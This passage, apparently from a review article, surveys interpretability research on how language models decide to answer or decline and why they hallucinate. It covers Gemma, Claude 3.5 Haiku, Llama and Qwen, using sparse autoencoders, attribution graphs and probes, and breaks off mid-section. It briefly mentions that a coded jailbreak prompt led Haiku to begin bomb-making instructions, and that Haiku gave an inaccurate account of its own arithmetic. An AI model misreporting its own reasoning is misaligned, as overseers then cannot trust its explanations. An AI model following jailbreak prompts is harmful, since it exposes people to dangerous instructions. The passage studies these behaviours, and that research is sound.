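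In Gemma 2, the known-name latent separates known from unknown names better than the unknown-name latent does, but steering with the unknown-name latent strongly affects refusals, while steering with the known-name latent has little effect. The best latent for detection therefore may not be the best one to steer when trying to reduce hallucination. Che and Li cite a replication on a Qwen model in which steering single features did not improve calibration.

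In the abstract on the conference website, Ferrando and colleagues write that their findings show models "can have self-knowledge", but in the paper they write only that models "might". The weaker wording fits the evidence better. Gemma's activations contain information about whether a name is familiar, and two latents track part of it, but it remains uncertain how much the model uses those two latents.

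### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

Even a perfect familiarity signal would not show whether a model knows the particular fact requested. Ferrando and colleagues chose the latents by their activation at the end of the name, but in "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the words that specify the fact come after the name. Because attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, the activation is the same whether the sentence continues with "was directed by" or "has a running time of".

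The rule for known names has the same limit, because it requires only two correct attributes. Gemma could get a film's director and genre right but its screenwriter wrong, and the film would still count as known. A strong known-name signal might even make this error more likely, by increasing attention to the name when the model has no stored answer to the question.

*Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that how often the name in a question and the correct answer occur together was a better predictor of whether models answered correctly than the popularity of either one. When models were wrong, they sometimes gave a more popular name, such as that of a better-known director. A model may therefore have seen a film's title thousands of times and still not know who directed it, if few of those texts mentioned the director.

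A signal that predicts such errors has to reflect the whole question, not only the name. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal just before the model's answer, and found a latent related to uncertainty that was more active before wrong answers.

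## Claude 3.5 Haiku: how the model decides to answer or decline

The Gemma experiments connect latents for unfamiliar names with refusals, but don't show most of the steps in between. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced some of these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. They concluded that Haiku declines questions by default in a chat, and answers when latents for a familiar person or topic suppress that default.

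On this account, a familiar name can suppress the model's default refusal even when the model lacks the requested fact, causing a hallucination. The evidence comes mainly from questions about four people, and from a tracing method that captures only part of what the model computes.

### A transcoder that spans many layers

An SAE shows which latents are active at one layer, but not how they produce the latents at later layers, because the MLPs in between combine their inputs in ways that are hard to follow. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, dealt with this by replacing the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For the third layer, for example:

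a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁→₃a₁ + D₂→₃a₂ + D₃→₃a₃

Here x₃ is the residual stream, a₃ is the list of latent values at that layer, and ŷ₃ is the transcoder's prediction of the MLP's output. Training minimises the prediction error across all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty levels off as a latent's value rises, so it shrinks strongly active latents less than an L1 penalty does.

Using a cross-layer transcoder makes the results much shorter. When Ameisen and colleagues traced an analogy between Zagreb and Copenhagen with a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a path of seven steps in which every latent represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer version reduced all seven to latents in the first layer. However, it can also hide real steps. In the same example, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark seemed to strengthen each other from layer to layer, and this interaction disappeared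 in the cross-layer version.

The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million latents across all layers. On average, 235 are active for each token, and the reconstruction error is 21.7 per cent.

### From the replacement model to the attribution graph

Replacing the real MLP outputs with the transcoder's predictions produces a replacement model, which copies the original imperfectly because errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model on prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in about half of the cases.

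To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back the difference between each real MLP output and the copy's prediction of it, and they fix the attention patterns and the rescaling of activations at their values in the original model. With these corrections, the copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

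With attention and rescaling fixed, the direct effect of one latent on another is a simple product:

effect of latent s on latent t = aₛ × wₛₜ

The effect of an earlier latent on a later one is the earlier latent's activation multiplied by the total weight of the direct paths between them. A latent's input is the sum of all the effects on it, and the latent is active if that input exceeds its threshold. An attribution graph is a diagram of these effects. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active latents, the error corrections and the likely next tokens.

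Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Software removes those with little influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explains. Researchers then group latents with related meanings by hand.

Because the graph describes the copy, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the activation of a group of latents in the original, then checking whether other latents and the answer changed as predicted. They chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. Some of the agreement is automatic, however, because the method holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, and any effect on latents before that layer has to match the graph. Changes in Haiku's answers are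 therefore better evidence than changes in those earlier latents.

In Ameisen and colleagues' wider tests, the graphs' estimates of how strongly one latent influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing the first latent. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after an intervention but much worse many layers later.

### What the graphs leave out

An attribution graph shows that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the earlier token. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and gave it three years to choose from, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a latent for text that follows "(B)". It did not show how Haiku picked 1945, because that step happened through attention.

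Freezing attention can reverse the result of an intervention. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, a coded prompt led Haiku to start explaining how to make a bomb and then stop with a sentence beginning "However". When the team set the latents for new sentences to zero, Haiku mostly refused directly if its attention was frozen, but continued with the instructions if its attention could change.

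This gap matters for hallucination because Ferrando and colleagues found that steering Gemma's known-name and unknown-name latents changed how much attention later heads paid to the name. The standard tracing method would miss a similar effect in Haiku. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University later extended the method by adding nodes for attention. The extension, described in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, works on a small Qwen model.

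The graphs also show only active latents, but a model may answer a question because something has suppressed a latent that would have led to a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues worked around this by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and focusing on latents that were active in at least one of the two. The method requires a good guess about which prompts to compare.

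Errors in the transcoder can completely hide the mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a garbled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error corrections, so they could not find what had activated the refusal latents. A graph could also look complete but be wrong, which would be more worrying. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model whose real computation took several steps. A cross-layer transcoder represented it as a sum of single steps that produced the same outputs, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this.

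### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

Lindsey and colleagues invented a person called Michael Batkin and gave Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting. Haiku completed it with pickleball. When they asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. The difference suggests that post-training tied this kind of refusal to the role of assistant.

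The graph for the start of the apology contains two competing paths. Latents related to sport make the name of a sport more likely, while a group of "can't answer" latents makes an apology more likely. These latents are usually active when an assistant questions the premise of a question or explains that it lacks information. They receive input from latents active in almost any chat, so the chat format alone pushes Haiku towards declining.

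A group of "unknown name" latents adds to this push. They receive input from the tokens of Batkin's name and from a latent for first names in general, so Haiku seems to treat a name as unfamiliar unless other latents intervene. The label needs some caution because these latents are consistently active on surnames, and the team named them based on their connections in the graph rather than the texts that activate them. Ferrando and colleagues, by contrast, chose Gemma's unknown-name latent because it separates unknown names from known ones.

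When asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, Haiku answered "Basketball" with 99.9 per cent probability. The unknown-name latents were 4 per cent as active as they were for Batkin, and the can't-answer latents were 10 per cent as active. Latents related to Jordan suppressed the can't-answer latents directly. They also activated "known answer" latents, which respond to questions about people or things that Haiku is likely to know about. These suppressed the can't-answer latents further.

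Other paths produced the word "basketball". One depended on the Jordan latents, and another made any sport a more likely answer. Haiku therefore seems to use partly separate mechanisms to find an answer and to determine whether it has one.

To illustrate how the default could work, suppose, with invented numbers, that the chat format adds 3 to the input of a can't-answer latent, an unfamiliar name adds 2, and the known-answer latents subtract 6 at full strength. For an unfamiliar name, the total is 3 + 2 = 5, so the latent is active. For Jordan, the total is 3 − 6 = −3, so the latent is inactive and Haiku can answer.

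### Steering each group of latents

If this account is right, weakening the can't-answer latents should make Haiku invent a sport for Batkin, and strengthening them should make it decline to name Jordan's. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the results for all three groups, with the strength of each change as a multiple of the latents' baseline activation:

| Person | Latents changed | Strength | Most likely start of the answer |
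|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | none | – | an apology (99.7%) |
| Batkin | can't answer | −10 | "Chess" (39%) |
| Batkin | known answer | +5 | "Chess" (51%) |
| Batkin | unknown name | −20 | "Chess" (88%) |
| Jordan | none | – | "Basketball" (99.9%) |
| Jordan | can't answer | +20 | a refusal (54%) |
| Jordan | known answer | −20 | words such as "Hypothetical" (91%) |
| Jordan | unknown name | +20 | "Basketball" (99%) |

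All three changes made Haiku guess a sport for Batkin. None of them added any information about him, so the guesses are consistent with the idea that the latents control whether Haiku answers rather than what it answers.

The results for Jordan are less consistent. Strengthening the can't-answer latents made a refusal the most likely response, but "Basketball" still had a probability of 34 per cent. Weakening the known-answer latents produced some words suggesting uncertainty, such as "Underspecified", but also "Playoffs", which looks more like confusion than an admission of ignorance.

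Strengthening the unknown-name latents did not produce a refusal. The can't-answer latents stayed at 8 per cent of their level for Batkin, so the signal apparently never reached them. The Jordan and known-answer latents could have suppressed them. With the invented numbers above, adding 2 for an unfamiliar name raises the total for Jordan only from −3 to −1. But Lindsey and colleagues report that stronger steering broke the model before it produced a refusal. The connection from unknown names to refusal may therefore be weaker than it appears in the graph, at least for a famous person.

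The steering strengths are a problem for all of these results because they push the latents far outside their normal range. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the strengths were high and conclude that they have identified "only a part of the story". When Che and Li swapped natural values in Gemma, it had almost no effect on refusals. The same test in Haiku would copy the known-answer latents' values from the Jordan prompt into the Batkin prompt. Changing a whole group of latents might work better than changing a single one, but steering at high strengths cannot establish that.

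### A false paper for Andrej Karpathy

Haiku also hallucinated without any steering. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, Haiku replied that it could not confidently name one.

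The graph for Batson resembled the one for Batkin. Latents for chats and for unknown names activated the can't-answer group, and none of the known-answer latents from the Jordan prompt were active. The team then activated those known-answer latents artificially. At a strength of 5, Haiku still declined to give a title, but described Batson as a researcher known for work in areas like computer science. At 15, it called him an American author and invented a work named "The Batson Principle", about ethical decisions in business.

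At the lower strength, the unknown-name and can't-answer latents had both already fallen to 10 per cent or less of their baseline. Haiku still declined to name a paper, so other parts of the model probably contribute to refusals too.

For Karpathy, several of the known-answer latents were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and in the graph they suppressed the unknown-name and can't-answer groups. Lindsey and colleagues infer that Haiku recognised the name, suppressed its default of declining to answer, and then made a plausible guess. In the invented example, known-answer latents at half strength subtract 3, enough to cancel what the chat format adds.

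However, weak activation alone cannot explain the difference. Haiku declined to answer about the invented Batkin even though the known-answer group reached 28 per cent of its level for Jordan. The stronger evidence is that Haiku stopped naming a false paper when the team pushed the group to −10 times its baseline. It instead replied that Karpathy had written many influential papers and asked which subject the user had in mind, without admitting ignorance.

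Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains that such errors can occur when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. That doesn't quite fit this case, because Haiku's guess drew on Karpathy's field. The problem was that a model can know about a person without knowing the particular fact, which also limits Gemma's familiarity latents.

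One wrong answer also doesn't prove that Haiku lacked the fact. It might have stored the title of a real Karpathy paper and failed to recall it, as Calderon and colleagues found other models do with many facts. Asking the question in several ways, or offering real and false titles to choose from, would help distinguish the two explanations.

### How far four people can support a general account

Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in some contexts. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as a biased sample. According to Anthropic's summary, understanding a graph takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

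The four examples are therefore good evidence that Haiku has a mechanism of this kind, but they do not show how many of its hallucinations the mechanism causes. To find out, researchers could record the known-answer and can't-answer latents on thousands of questions and measure how well they predict invented answers. They would also need to compare these predictions with those from a simple measure of how famous each name is.

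The claim about a default is also broader than the examples. Anthropic's summary describes a circuit that makes Haiku say it lacks the information to answer "any given question". Direct connections from general chat latents support this, but all four example questions name a person, so they do not show what suppresses the default when a user asks how many legs a spider has. Lindsey and colleagues note that the known-answer latents seem to respond to more than familiar names, and leave open how Haiku determines that it knows an answer.

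The mechanism may not involve much self-knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues consider it possible that Haiku is just guessing what it is likely to know from how familiar the name is. In the Karpathy case, such a guess would have been reasonable but wrong.

The experiments also do not show that Haiku can report on the mechanism, since an apology for lacking information may not describe what happened inside the model. Haiku's explanation of its own arithmetic, for example, did not match its graph. The graph for 36 + 59 has one path that estimates the total and another that works out the last digit. When the team asked how it had reached 95, Haiku described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. Models can also have defaults of this kind other than refusal. Gemma 3, for example, tends to answer "no" when researchers ask whether they have altered its activations.

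### A small test in Gemma 2, in English and Arabic

Haiku's weights are private, but other researchers can apply the method to open models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe Circuit Tracer, a software library that first supported Gemma 2 2B and a small Llama model, with a separate transcoder for each layer. *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B* (2026), a forum post, repeats the comparison between Jordan and Batkin with Circuit Tracer.

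The test used the base model, which does not refuse by default, so it measured how Gemma completed sentences. After "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Gemma gave "basketball" a probability of 72.8 per cent. For Batkin, the most likely word was "golf", at 12.1 per cent, and "basketball" had 3.4 per cent.

Jordan activated 4,697 latents that Batkin did not. Adding them to the Batkin sentence raised the probability of "basketball" to 8.7 per cent, and doubling their strength raised it to 12.5 per cent, just enough to make it the most likely word. At five times the strength, the probability fell to 1.6 per cent and the most likely word was "course".

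According to the post, latents for recognising names are sufficient to cause a hallucination. But such a large set probably includes latents for basketball, so the intervention may have copied the fact from one sentence to the other. The Haiku experiment avoided this problem, because its known-answer latents made Haiku answer "chess" for Batkin rather than Jordan's sport.

Removing the 4,697 latents from the Jordan sentence had about the same effect as removing the same number of random latents. The probability of "basketball" fell by 30 percentage points, compared with an average of 29 for the random latents.

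The post also identifies 106 latents that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but not for the invented names. Removing them had an effect of 1.8 per cent, compared with 7.0 per cent for a random set of 535 latents, and the post concludes that the shared latents are not specific to recognising names. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because the shared latents had a slightly larger effect per latent.

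The Arabic test covered three pairs of names. Adding Jordan's latents to the Batkin sentence raised the probability of the Arabic word for "ball" from 18.7 to 28.0 per cent, but doubling their strength lowered it to 5.2 per cent. *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B* suggests that Arabic names tolerate less steering than English ones, but latents for the Eiffel Tower tolerated double strength even in Arabic. The two languages also did not get the same test, because the Arabic sentence changed Batkin's first name from Michael to Muhammad. The post acknowledges that any difference may come from a shortage of Arabic training text.

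In Arabic, Gemma's most likely answer for the location of the Eiffel Tower was Dubai, at 31.9 per cent. Adding the Eiffel Tower latents to a sentence about an invented tower raised the probability of Dubai from 2.8 to 7.5 per cent, so the intervention transferred a false association in much the same way as a true one.

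## Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2: features for uncertainty and for being wrong

Recognising a name does not guarantee knowing the requested fact, so researchers have also looked for latents that respond to the whole question or to the answer the model is about to give. Some of these latents predict errors, but removing those latents rarely corrects the errors.

### An "unknown" latent just before the answer

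In a chat, a few fixed tokens separate the user's question from the model's reply. Because these tokens come after the whole question, their activations can carry information about both the name and the requested fact. Ferrando and colleagues searched for latents at one of these tokens in Gemma 2B, a first-generation Gemma chat model with 18 layers. They used their questions about films, cities and songs, but left out those about basketball players because the model declined almost all of them. They also removed any other question it declined, so every remaining answer was either right or wrong.

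A model may be slightly unsure even when it is right, so the team compared how strongly each latent was active, not just whether it was active. For a latent that is more active before errors, their measure, the t-statistic, is:

t = (average before wrong answers − average before right answers) ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of answers. As with the latents for names, the team took each latent's worst score across the question types and chose the latent for which that score was best.

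A large t-statistic shows that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference may still be small. Suppose two groups of answers average 2.5 and 2.0, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The t-statistic is 3.5 with 100 answers per group and 35 with 10,000, but the AUROC is only about 0.64 in both cases if the values follow a bell curve.

The latent the team chose, in layer 13, had an AUROC of 0.73 on test questions. Its F1 score of 0.72 is modest because labeling every answer as wrong would score 0.67 if half the answers were wrong.

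The latent is also active on news reports about undisclosed facts, including reports of a fire whose cause "remains under investigation", a man whose condition the police had not disclosed, and a shooting "for reasons unknown". It therefore seems to represent missing information in general. Gemma might use the same concept for facts missing from a text and facts the model itself lacks. But the latent might also track how obscure a question is, regardless of whether Gemma can answer it. Comparing two models with different training data, as Kadavath and colleagues did, would help to separate these explanations.

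Ferrando and colleagues found similar latents in Gemma 2 9B. They did not report steering with these latents, so the results concern only prediction.

### Separating uncertainty from error

A model's confidence doesn't always match whether it is right. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that track uncertainty and correctness separately in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used 14,042 four-option exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, half to find the latents and half to test them.

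They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities that the model gave to the four options:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and about 1.39 when all four are equally likely. The team counted answers in the lowest quarter of entropy as confident and those in the highest quarter as unsure, and set aside the middle half. They then tested whether each latent tended to be more active on one group of answers than on another:

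- **Unsure right answers against confident right answers.** All of these answers are right, so a difference points to uncertainty.
- **Confident wrong answers against confident right answers.** All of these answers are confident, so a difference points to error.

Latents that passed only the uncertainty test are "pure uncertainty" latents, and those that passed only the error test are "pure incorrectness" latents. Latents that passed both are "confounded". Neither test used answers that were both uncertain and wrong.

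The team also repeated the sorting with a median split, which keeps every question and divides them at the middle value of entropy. Many latents changed group:

| Group | Latents in Llama | Kept their label | Latents in Gemma | Kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | 700 | 38.7% | 7,766 | 61.1% |
| Pure incorrectness | 255 | 7.5% | 3,778 | 16.4% |
| Mixed | 102 | 90.2% | 934 | 63.1% |

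Most of the pure incorrectness latents became mixed. A latent is called pure if it failed to reach significance on the other test, so it may still be related to the other property. Patel and colleagues argue that the stricter cutoff isolates the clearest cases, but the pure incorrectness group depends heavily on which cutoff is used.

### Suppressing each group

To find out what the latents do, the team set them to zero at the last prompt token and left the rest of the activation unchanged. They tested up to five latents per layer from each group.

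Suppressing a single pure uncertainty latent lowered accuracy by as much as 10.2 percentage points in Llama and 8.7 in Gemma. Only some of these latents are essential, although Patel and colleagues use that word for the whole group. In Llama, 63 of the 160 they tested could be suppressed one at a time without reducing accuracy, and suppressing all 63 together hardly changed it. Accuracy fell most when the suppressed latent was in the late layers, where a latent can act almost directly on the scores of the answer letters. Suppressing such a latent could spoil an answer even if the model doesn't use it as a measure of doubt.

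Pure incorrectness latents had very little effect on accuracy. In Llama, the average change was −0.03 points, and 68 per cent of the 137 latents tested had almost no effect. In Gemma, the average change was −0.01 points, though only 42 per cent of its 195 latents had no effect at all.

Chance may explain part of this result. The team tested thousands of latents without correcting for the number of tests. Among 4,000 latents unrelated to errors, about 200 would reach the usual significance level (p < 0.05) by chance, half of them in the right direction. Suppressing such latents would have no effect, and they would not predict errors on new questions. Classifiers trained on the pure incorrectness latents did perform near chance on new questions.

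Suppressing mixed latents improved accuracy only when the team screened them first. The team kept 55 of Llama's 102 mixed latents, choosing those whose individual removal lowered entropy without lowering accuracy. Suppressing all 55 raised accuracy on the test half from 61.9 to 63.0 per cent, or about 77 more correct answers out of 7,021. For Gemma the gain was 0.2 points, or about 14 questions. Suppressing random latents that had passed the same screen made almost no difference, so the screening alone does not explain Llama's gain. But when the team selected 86 mixed latents by entropy alone, suppressing them cut accuracy by 10.8 points. The harm that Patel and colleagues attribute to mixed latents therefore comes from only some of them, and Llama's accuracy depends on some of the others.

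The same 55 latents improved Llama's accuracy by 0.8 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and by 0.7 points on RACE, a reading test.

The intervention also made Llama much more confident, reducing its average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205. A model has an entropy of about 0.82 when it gives one option a 75 per cent probability and divides the rest equally, and about 0.2 when it gives one option 96 per cent. Since Llama was still wrong on 37 per cent of questions, suppressing these latents probably made it badly overconfident. For a user worried about hallucination, this overconfidence could outweigh a gain of one point.

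### Abstaining with three latents

Patel and colleagues found the mixed latents more useful for deciding when Llama should abstain. They trained a classifier on three mixed latents from layer 18 of 32 to predict whether Llama's answer would be right. Software then withholds the answer if the predicted chance is below a threshold.

At a threshold of 0.6, accuracy on the answered questions rises from 62 to 81 per cent, but coverage, the share of questions answered, falls to 53 per cent. Per 1,000 questions:

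- Without abstention, Llama gets 619 right and 381 wrong.
- With abstention, it answers 528, of which 81.3 per cent, or 429, are right and 99 are wrong.
- The rule therefore withholds 619 − 429 = 190 right answers and 381 − 99 = 282 wrong ones.

Accuracy rises because the rule removes about three errors for every two right answers it loses. If a right answer scores 1 point and an error loses L points, answering everything scores 619 − 381L, while following the rule scores 429 − 99L. The rule therefore gives a better score when L is more than 190/282, or about 0.67.

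Other thresholds give other trade-offs. The team also tried adding "I don't know" as a fifth option, so that Llama could abstain by itself:

| Rule | Answered per 1,000 | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 619 | 381 | 61.9% |
| "I don't know" option | 912 | 581 | 331 | 63.7% |
| Threshold of 0.3 | 896 | 591 | 305 | 66.0% |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 644 | 489 | 155 | 75.9% |
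| Threshold of 0.6 | 528 | 429 | 99 | 81.3% |
| Threshold of 0.7 | 428 | 370 | 58 | 86.6% |

Accuracy almost always rises when a model answers fewer questions, so methods should be compared at the same coverage, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues. Llama answers about 91 per cent of questions with its own abstentions, and the closest threshold, 0.3, gives 90 per cent coverage. At that level the latents are ahead by only 2.3 points, far less than the 18-point gap between 64 and 81 per cent.

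The latents were also slightly worse than the entropy of Llama's output at predicting right answers, with an AUROC of 0.787 compared with 0.805. Entropy is a simpler signal because it needs no SAE, but it is available only after the last layer. Patel and colleagues did not report how well abstention works with entropy.

Llama used the "I don't know" option poorly, but at least one other model abstains according to its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's decisions to abstain followed its confidence much more closely than the difficulty of the question, and that it abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77 per cent.

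### HalluSAE: detecting hallucinations with 100 latents

Four-option multiple-choice questions are easier to score than ordinary replies. *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a hallucination detector for short written answers from Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of 131,072 latents.

Chen and colleagues first choose which layers to use by measuring, for each layer, the squared distance between the latent values for an answer and the average values for factual answers. They call this distance "potential energy". The gap in potential energy between hallucinated and factual answers was close to zero up to layer 22, then grew about 20-fold between layers 23 and 35. They compare this to a phase transition, such as water freezing. A simpler explanation for part of the growth is that activations tend to be larger in later layers, and squaring the distances exaggerates this.

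Within those layers, the method scores each latent by how directly it favours the wrong answer over the right one:

score = z × d·(u₁ − u₂)

Here z is the latent's value and d is its direction. The model uses the direction u₁ to calculate the score of the wrong answer's token and u₂ to calculate the score of the right answer's token. The method keeps the 100 latents with the largest average scores and trains a linear classifier on them.

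Chen and colleagues trained the classifier on part of a set of 1,800 answers from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on 4,000 answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA, without further training. They compared it with eight other methods, including these four:

| Method | Signal | AUROC on HaluEval | AUROC on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | differences in meaning among 10 sampled answers | 0.63 | 0.72 |
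| SelfCheckGPT | agreement among 5 sampled answers | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| SAPLMA | a linear probe on one layer | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| HaloScope | a small neural network on six layers | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| HalluSAE | 100 latents from 13 layers | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The HalluSAE paper attributes its lead over SAPLMA and HaloScope to the latents, which it argues separate concepts that ordinary activations mix together. The comparison does not isolate that cause. SAPLMA used only one layer, and HaloScope's neural network took 21,504 numbers as input but had only 1,260 training examples, so it could easily have learned accidental patterns. A fairer test would give HalluSAE's classifier the original activations from the same 13 layers.

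The labelling was reasonably careful. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference, and a human reviewer made the final decision. The team removed ambiguous cases, such as numbers without units and partly correct answers, which made up only 4 per cent of the HaluEval answers and 2 per cent of the TriviaQA ones. Every method was scored against the same labels, so labelling alone is unlikely to explain HalluSAE's lead. But the team also told GPT-4o to mark irrelevant and incomplete answers as incorrect, which makes the category broader than hallucination. Half of the answers in each set were hallucinations, and the HaluEval errors were all wrong numbers or wrong names.

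HalluSAE's lead over HaloScope also shrinks from 0.085 to 0.015 on TriviaQA, which is close to what sampling error could produce. The paper gives HalluSAE's AUROC on TriviaQA as 0.804 in one place and 0.840 in another, a difference larger than the 0.015 lead.

Some of the latents may respond to an answer's content rather than to whether it is wrong. One is active on answers that replace the correct year with 1993, but a latent that only represents 1993 would also be active on these answers, and would look like an error latent if that year appeared mostly in wrong answers.

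### Other models and other topics

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) adapted HalluSAE to two small Gemma 3 chat models and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The latents it selected predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.761 for sets of 100 randomly chosen active latents, so the elaborate selection added very little. The adaptation used fixed layers instead of searching for them as HalluSAE does, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

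The team also measured how much each latent's activation depended on four incidental factors: the letter of the right answer, the wording of the prompt, the order of the options, and the topic or length of the text. A latent failed if it ranked in the top fifth on any of these. By that rule, 95.5 per cent of HalluSAE's latents failed in every setting where the classifier used them. The rule is strict, because about 59 per cent of latents would fail it even if the four rankings were random and independent. The observed rate is still far higher, and a detector that relies on question format may stop working when the format changes.

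Changes of topic cause similar problems. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) used SQuAD, a set of passages with questions that the passage may or may not answer, to look for Gemma 2 latents that track whether a question is answerable. The best latents were about 80% accurate on SQuAD. Several also did well on equations with a missing value, but they did badly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Probes on the original activations scored higher on SQuAD, but their accuracy also varied widely on the other datasets.

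At an earlier layer, the dictionary contained good latents for BoolQ, for the equations and for questions about celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had not selected them. Combining more latents improved results on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

### Why a latent can predict an error without causing it

Chen and colleagues describe HalluSAE's latents as causes of hallucination, but they never changed a latent's value to see what happened. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues did this in Gemma 3, HalluSAE's latents moved the gap in score between the right answer and the strongest wrong one by an average of 1.76, compared with 0.24 for random latents. But only 0.33 per cent of the interventions on wrong answers produced the right answer, compared with 0.35 per cent for random latents.

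Changing a latent can leave a wrong answer unchanged when the latent and the error share a cause. For example, an obscure question may activate a latent for missing information and also lead to a wrong answer, without either affecting the other.

The latent's direction may also favour neither answer. Under HalluSAE's formula, a latent with a value of 5 and an overlap of 0.2 with both the right and wrong answers adds 1 to each score. This leaves the gap between the scores unchanged, even if the latent is reliably active before errors. The latent could still affect the answer through later layers, which the formula ignores.

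The latents that best detect something are often not the best ones to steer, as with Gemma's familiarity latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) found that Gemma 2 latents chosen for their effect on the output worked much better for steering than latents whose activity closely matched a concept in the input. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that choosing latents only by their statistical association with a behaviour made steering worse.

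In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may use a latent even if an intervention on it fails, and that a successful intervention may work through a route the model does not normally use.

Accuracy may also be the wrong outcome to measure. If Llama lacks a fact, suppressing a latent that signals the gap cannot supply the fact. Such a latent would appear to have no effect in Patel and colleagues' suppression tests, which required Llama to choose one of four answers. A better test would add "I don't know" to the options and count how often Llama chooses it when the latent is suppressed.

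## Qwen3.6: features compared with simpler probes, and steering that made answers worse

Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, so a latent that predicts hallucination has to offer something that a simple probe does not. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, 2026) compared the two on Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model trained to reason before it answers. Vicentino searched for latents that separate known names from unknown ones, as Ferrando and colleagues had done in Gemma 2, and then tested whether these latents could improve the model's decisions about when to decline. The best latent scored below two simple probes, and the only intervention with a clear effect made Qwen's answers worse.

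### One latent against two probes

The latent came from layer 31 of the model, in a TopK dictionary. Vicentino tested it on several types of name together and compared it with two probes that read the original activations. Logistic regression learns a weight for each number in the activation, adds up the weighted numbers and converts the total into a probability that the name is known. A penalty on large weights makes it less likely to fit accidents in the training examples. The other probe is a difference of means, the method Che and Li used in Gemma:

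score = x · (average activation for known names − average activation for unknown names)

| Method | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best single latent, layer 31 | 0.814 | 0.731 to 0.898 |
| Difference of means | 0.859 | – |
| Logistic regression, layer 32 | 0.887 | 0.823 to 0.941 |

The intervals show how much the AUROCs might change with a different sample of names. The latent's interval comes from a bootstrap, which involves drawing as many names as the test set contains, at random and with repeats allowed, and recalculating the AUROC. This is done many times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

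Vicentino calls the latent and the logistic regression statistically indistinguishable. This means the test was too small to separate them, but it doesn't show that they are equally good. A standard formula for the sampling error of an AUROC gives intervals about this wide for 50 to 65 names in each group. If the two estimates were independent, the gap of 0.073 would be about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. But names that are easy for one method are probably easy for the other, so calculating the difference between the methods on the same names in each bootstrap sample could detect a smaller gap.

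Based on these figures, an SAE isn't needed just to detect unfamiliar names in Qwen. Vicentino accepts this and says the latent's value is its interpretability.

### Removing 200 latents

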